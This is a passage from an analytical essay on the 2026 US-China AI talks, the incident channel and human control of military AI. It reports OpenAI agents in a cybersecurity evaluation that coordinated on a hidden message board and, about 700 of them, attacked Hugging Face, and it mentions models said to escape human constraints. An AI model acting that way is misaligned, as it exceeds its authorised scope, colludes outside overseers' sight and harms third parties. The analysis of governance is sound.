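Critics who call these agreements empty are right that none of them has led a government to cap AI training, give up a military use it wanted, or let foreign inspectors into a data centre. They can also point to the Seoul thresholds, which ministers planned but did not deliver. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for controls on AI, called the Geneva outcome "an empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. The outcome resembles the face-saving compromises Mantilla described in earlier weapons talks.

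Kerry and colleagues give the most developed reply, though they wrote it in early 2025, before several of these disappointments. They argue that a loose network of institutes, standards bodies and summits suits AI better than a single global authority, because AI changes quickly and no government understands it fully. Many groups can try different approaches, and if one fails, others can carry on. They compare this with the internet, whose technical rules come from largely voluntary organisations with little government involvement.

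The comparison works for some kinds of cooperation. A company that ignores the internet's shared protocols cuts itself off from everyone else, so it hardly needs more encouragement to follow them. This is partly true of testing methods and a common format for incident reports, but not of limits on training. The network has spread testing methods and reports but no limits on training. Kerry and colleagues accept that broader groups have less common ground, and that any wide agreement on military AI would first require agreement between the United States and China.

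The agreements have also given people a shared vocabulary, some of which has entered law. The EU's 2025 code of practice for the most capable models, which helps companies comply with the AI Act, covers risks from biological weapons and from loss of control, much as the Seoul ministers did. California passed a law the same year requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks like those the companies had promised in Seoul. Some companies had created such frameworks before the summit, so the agreements were only partly responsible. But they helped make the frameworks normal, which probably made it easier for legislators to require them.

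Published promises give critics something specific to cite. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish details of its safety testing until weeks later. That August, 60 British members of parliament signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul pledge, while Google maintained that it was meeting its commitments. The letter carried no penalty, but Tingley and Tomz's experiment suggests that such criticism is most damaging when someone has kept only part of a promise. It would be hard to write a similar letter about a government, because governments at these summits made so few promises that could be checked.

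## What brought the United States and China to AI talks

Most international declarations on AI have required little of the United States or China. But in 2026 the two governments began talks on AI, and in September they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. These talks are a good test of the four views because they involve the two governments whose restraint matters most. Officials and experts in both countries also gave their reasons publicly at the time, so we can compare those reasons with when events happened.

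### Two years between meetings

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the two sides approached the meeting very differently. China's foreign ministry put its North America department in charge and seemed to treat AI, like climate change before it, as a subject that could steady the whole relationship. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which was more interested in safety and misuse. The two sides published separate accounts of the meeting instead of a joint statement.

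When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Formal discussion of AI risks then stopped. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and his administration showed little interest in safety talks and argued with Beijing mostly about chips.

Some prominent Chinese specialists wanted talks to resume. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for official talks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter AI Safety in China. At the Munich Security Conference in February, Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks.

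Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the "two A.I. superpowers" would start talking and wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. In the same interview he described Mythos, a new model from Anthropic, as a sudden jump in capability. Trump was less definite. He told Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails "when we are competing with each other", but then said he wanted some. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the governments would hold a dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent had expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to begin.

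### The September agreement

By 21 July the two governments were planning AI talks for September (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). Also in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on a message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

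In September, people inside the leading companies gave the public more reasons to worry. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest at risks he considered reckless. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at about 10 percent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that competition did not justify recklessness. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) describes these statements as helping to set the stage for the summit. By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit.

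American and Chinese negotiators held their first AI talks under Trump on the weekend before the summit, as part of trade consultations. Bessent focused on creating the incident channel, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. As his visit ended, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the presidents had reached no formal AI agreement, but that American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the two met. The White House published the terms that night, but officials had evidently worked out at least the basic idea before the presidents discussed it.

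On 29 September, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. An executive order on the same subject was dated that day, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter. In December, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord can't have caused the agreement with China, which came four days earlier, but the same public alarm may have encouraged both.

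### Whether the November exchange took place

The two governments had promised another exchange on AI in November. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement "firmly in command". He also warned against illusions about how far the two countries differed.

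Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. Trump told NBC afterwards that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports. Bessent went further the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence".

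It is unclear whether officials held the separate exchange the governments had promised. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as due. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *China-US AI Dialogue: What to Discuss Next* (2026) still gave November as the planned date and did not report that the exchange had taken place. Either government could count the presidents' conversation as the exchange, but it would be a poor substitute for specialists comparing safety tests. As of early December, no public document from a separate meeting appears to exist.

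### Two accounts of the same agreements

Comparing the two governments' statements shows how much they really agreed on. In September the statements had nearly the same structure. Both announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, a further exchange and a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes them, and the main difference is in what they call the technology:

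| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Subject of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |

The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese government still called it AI in its own announcement. Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, and he told federal agencies to do the same in an executive order that left the legal definition unchanged. So the phrase "super intelligence dialogue" doesn't mean the two governments agreed to discuss machines that could outwit humanity. The choice of term was partly a contest over who names the technology, the kind of contest Chinese officials have in mind when they talk about discourse power.

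Accounts differed more on what the presidents had said. Sputnik's *White House: Leaders Agree to Say "Super Intelligence"* (2026) repeats an account in which Trump told Xi that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate on it. Trump may well have said so in private, but in public he emphasised winning, and after the September summit he was reluctant to add guardrails that might weaken the American lead.

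American and Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differed on substance. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Xinhua did not mention an agreement about military AI. Either Bessent had turned a general remark about human control into a military commitment, or China had accepted the commitment but chose not to publish it. Either way, other governments would find it hard to hold China to such a commitment.

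Even Bessent's own account leaves it unclear what the rule would cover. He first spoke of "any military decisions", which would include a drone choosing a target. Later in the same interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A general who orders an offensive and then lets software choose the targets would satisfy the second version but not the first. On the day of the interview, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons.

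### What each explanation predicts

Four explanations for the talks are plausible, and they predict different things:

| Explanation | When governments should move | What they should talk about | Who should carry the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists and insiders persuaded officials | After long contact or public warnings, even if little else has changed | The experts' concepts, with similar reasons on both sides | Researchers and company staff with access to leaders |
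| New capabilities and incidents alarmed them | Soon after a powerful new model or an accident | The particular danger that the event exposed | Security and technical officials |
| The American lead brought China to the table | When China falls behind, with less interest as it catches up | Limits on American AI, or access to it | Chinese officials approaching Americans |
| AI was part of a wider bargain | When trade talks are due | AI as one item among tariffs, minerals and chips | Trade and finance officials |

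More than one explanation can be true. For example, a frightening event may make officials want to talk, while experts supply the proposals and trade officials are the ones already meeting.

### Shocks that both governments noticed

Mythos appeared shortly before the two governments agreed to talk. Bessent praised its capabilities in the interview where he announced the talks. On 13 May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks, cited Mythos as an example of how quickly AI was advancing and why its risks had become a global issue. Bessent and CICIR were not responding to each other, so this is fairly good evidence that the model influenced thinking on both sides.

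The first purpose Bessent gave for the talks, keeping powerful models from non-state actors, also fits, because it becomes more urgent when a model is suddenly much more capable. It requires little sacrifice from either government, since neither wants criminals to have such a model. Critics of the race narrative say governments will recognise shared dangers like this one once they look for them.

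The break-in at Hugging Face may have added urgency to Chinese experts' earlier proposal for a channel to communicate about AI incidents, though it came too late to explain the May agreement. Before the break-in, officials could treat escaping AI agents as hypothetical, but now hundreds of them had attacked another company without anyone ordering it. If the target had been a Chinese company, Beijing might have suspected the American government. In October, *What the US and China Will Discuss on AI in November*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, said the channel was meant to let both sides learn quickly when a model escapes control. The chief executive of Hugging Face was among the industry leaders who briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, the day Xi's visit began.

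This evidence is incomplete, because no official has said that the break-in led to the channel. And because Mythos is a powerful American model, a Chinese official alarmed by it could have wanted talks out of fear of the technology, fear of what the United States might do with it, or both.

### Bessent's claim about the American lead

On 23 June, Bessent told the Economic Club of New York that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead, and that the United States therefore had to stay ahead. Guancha's *The Biggest Risk of AI Is China Overtaking the US* (2026) reports the speech from the Chinese side, with evident irritation. If Bessent is right, the talks support the view that governments act under pressure, although he did not describe any threat.

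The timing is mostly evidence against the claim that the American lead in AI brought China to the talks. That lead may have grown in 2026, but China was already willing to talk. It attended the Bletchley summit in 2023 and the Geneva talks in 2024, and both governments said after Geneva that they wanted to continue. Washington was the reluctant party during the two-year gap that followed. Prominent Chinese specialists called for more talks in January and February 2026, before Mythos had shown how far ahead the Americans were.

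China also stayed interested in talks as its models improved. It agreed to the incident channel two months after Moonshot released Kimi K3, and in November it called for more coordination. If Xiaomeng Lu is right about Chinese motives, better models made China more eager to engage, which is almost the opposite of Bessent's claim.

It is more plausible that the American lead in AI made the talks easier for Americans to accept. Trump thought guardrails between competitors were awkward, but a president can more easily defend talking to a rival if he believes he is winning. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that some former American officials said talks would also give Washington insight into Beijing's progress and vulnerabilities.

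According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators argue that Washington asked for AI talks because it feared losing ground, particularly after China formed partnerships with 28 countries at the Shanghai conference in July. But the July partnerships can't explain an agreement reached in May. Each side had a reason to tell its own public that the other had asked for the talks, so neither side's account is good evidence of who needed them more. Both accounts fit the view that governments use AI diplomacy to improve their standing.

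### The trade channel

The choice of negotiators fits the trade explanation best. In 2024, diplomats and national security officials led the Geneva talks. According to a Fudan University commentary that cites Reuters, the two countries' trade teams took over most of the coordination after the Beijing summit because they already met often and had a working relationship. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the September AI talks as part of economic and trade consultations.

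In his June speech, Treasury Secretary Bessent described himself as both a key figure in American AI policy and the main official responsible for economic relations with China. His involvement would be strong evidence that AI was a trade matter if he had only the second role, but he might have led the talks because of either one.

AI was also only one item in a longer list of results. In September the presidents extended their trade truce by two months, and both governments reaffirmed a plan to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that China promised to buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal, that the Americans pressed for more rare earths, and that the two militaries were to sign a memorandum on crisis communication. A modest AI agreement would have been easy to include in such a package, because both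 presidents wanted the summit to look productive and an incident channel would require little of either side and alarm few people at home.

But there is no sign that either government paid for the AI agreement. The obvious payment would have been looser chip controls, and Washington did the reverse. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted China's use of advanced chips further, including those in overseas data centres. China had already complained in an editorial, China Daily's *China-US Dialogue and Cooperation on AI Help Manage Risks* (2026), that the United States was urging cooperation on AI while restricting exports. Even so, Xi called for more coordination on AI safety at the meeting. If China had been selling its cooperation, this would have been a good time to withdraw it. (If officials did not hold their November exchange, the new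 restrictions are one possible reason, but neither government has said so.)

China probably had a broader political motive. Liu (2026) observes in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* that after the May summit the White House publicized deals, while Beijing publicized a doctrine of "strategic stability" between the two countries. CICIR presented AI as one area in which to build that stability, and China had approached the Geneva talks in a similar way two years earlier. On this reading, Beijing values AI talks partly for the dialogue itself. This motive involves neither payment nor coercion, but it is only weak evidence that Chinese officials have come to fear AI.

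### Whether scientists and insiders persuaded officials

Experts more plausibly influenced the content of the agreement than its timing. On 12 May, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wrote that a sweeping framework was unrealistic and that the two countries should look for narrow areas of shared risk. She suggested exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety, exercises based on possible crises, work on common terms, and a way to communicate about AI incidents. Months later, the governments agreed on a way to communicate about incidents. In November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare their testing practices, in line with Xiao's suggestion of exchanges on evaluation.

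Xiao's research centre had been discussing these matters, including what counts as an incident, with Americans for years, so the idea of an incident line could plausibly have reached both governments through people who took part. But the idea is not unusual, and an official who had never read Xiao might also have suggested it. Washington and Moscow set up such a line during the Cold War, and American commentators immediately compared the new channel to that "red telephone".

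Bessent's reasons also changed in a way that persuasion would explain. In May he spoke mainly of keeping models from non-state actors. On 16 September he was open to discussing risks that both countries faced (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). By November he wanted to avoid "a misunderstanding between our two systems". Xiao had already warned in May that one country might mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. However, new reasons point to persuasion under Ulbert and colleagues' test only if circumstances outside the talks have stayed the same, and the break-in at Hugging Face had changed them a great deal.

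Bessent didn't abandon his old reasons either. ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) quotes him as saying on 8 September that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else would matter". Less than two weeks later, he negotiated the incident channel. He may have been addressing different audiences, or he may think that a country can race and still want to hear about its rival's accidents. In either case, Washington took up one of the experts' proposals without accepting their criticism of the race.

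The governments agreed to talk in May and were planning the meeting by July, so the September warnings cannot explain that decision. The warnings could have influenced what the governments agreed. Company leaders had access, since Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg attended the state dinner for Xi. That week, OpenAI also called for secure channels through which governments could share information about AI threats. But Bessent had already been working on the incident channel the previous weekend, and the executives' message was mixed. When Amodei announced his slowdown, he also warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead.

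The warnings probably had more influence on American domestic policy. The White House Accord followed them by a few weeks and, like them, concerns American companies. At Shenzhen, Trump still rejected global regulation that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### How loss of control entered Chinese texts

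The evidence of persuasion is better on the Chinese side, where the language experts use has steadily spread closer to the leadership. Chinese officials had called for human control of AI since at least 2023, but this can mean little more than holding people responsible for what machines do, which is less specific than a worry about losing control of AI.

Fu Ying's speech in Munich in February 2026 was about catastrophic risk in general. In May, Xiao's colleague Sun Chenghao listed loss of control over AI agents among the cross-border dangers the two countries should assess together. Two days later, CICIR warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. CICIR drew on the International AI Safety Report, as Xiao had, but used it to describe how fast AI was advancing. This matters because CICIR is affiliated with China's security ministry, and its readers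 include officials who would distrust a warning from an American company.

Xi referred to loss of control over AI in his Shanghai speech in July. In November, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence*, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

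The idea appeared first among internationally connected experts, then in a think tank close to the state, a speech by Xi, and the party's journal. Haas, Adler and Risse would expect roughly this path if an epistemic community were influencing a government. The later steps are weaker evidence than the earlier ones, because a party journal would be likely to elaborate on a subject Xi had raised. The same order could also have occurred if experts knew what the leadership wanted to hear, or if Chinese officials learned about the danger from the same incidents as everyone else.

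Other evidence suggests that most of the Chinese state still means something else by AI safety. If Graylin's contacts are right that regulators mainly understand it as control of information, officials will ask a Chinese developer whether its model contradicts the official account of history more often than whether it might copy itself to another computer. It is hard to tell which meaning officials intend, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". In Xinhua's English account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi wants to guard against "safety risks", while EconoTimes reports the phrase as "security risks". A Chinese official could sincerely use the word to refer to censorship, cyberattacks or AI that escapes human control.

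These reports are compatible if different parts of the government have different concerns. Diplomats and foreign policy institutes may have taken up the concern about losing control of AI, while the regulators who deal with companies have not. Xi's speech gives those regulators a reason to do the same. The best sign that they had done so would be a rule requiring Chinese companies to test advanced models for deception or escape before release, since such a rule would do little to impress foreigners unless China enforced it.

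Chinese experts have also set conditions. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanging incident reports and evaluation methods, but she wrote in May that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks the United States defined alone. She also objected to using AI security to justify restricting open models or scientific exchange. Her position suggests that Chinese support for safety measures depends partly on who designs them.

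### How far the result goes beyond words

The incident channel is the most substantial result, but it was still mostly a promise at the end of November. On 10 November, Bessent said only that the two countries had agreed to establish it. EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, and Berkowitz had noted in September that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify.

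These details determine whether the channel leads to disclosure. Suppose an American company finds that its AI agents have entered a Chinese hospital's computers. The US government would have to learn of this from the company, decide that it was serious enough to report, and tell China before Chinese investigators found out. At each step someone would have a reason to wait, since the report would embarrass the company and might reveal a weakness. If the rules didn't define "serious", a government could withhold a report without violating them.

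Yuyuan Tantian reports that people involved in the Chinese negotiations left such specifics for November because they were short of time in September. It suggests that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk, and then on which incidents to report, how quickly, and with what information. It also asks what should happen if a government fails to report. Agreement on these points would move the channel from words to disclosure on the commitment scale. The uncertainty about whether officials met in November matters because that meeting was meant to supply the details.

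Exchanging testing practices would also count as disclosure, but only a limited kind, because a government can explain how it tests models without revealing how a particular model performed. This may be the right place to begin, since shared methods would make later results comparable, but neither government would learn from it whether its rival had built something dangerous.

A real ban on AI making military decisions would be a serious limit, since neither army could gain speed by acting without people. The version Bessent described has no published text, no definition of a major operation and no way to check compliance. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted more than a week after the summit that neither side had explained how it would work. It is therefore best classed as a statement rather than a real limit. If China confirms that the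 agreement exists, it does go further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

In Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would be harder for both than an incident channel, which is used only after something has gone wrong. A rule about releases could delay a finished product that a government wanted. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, with the tariff cuts still unfinished.
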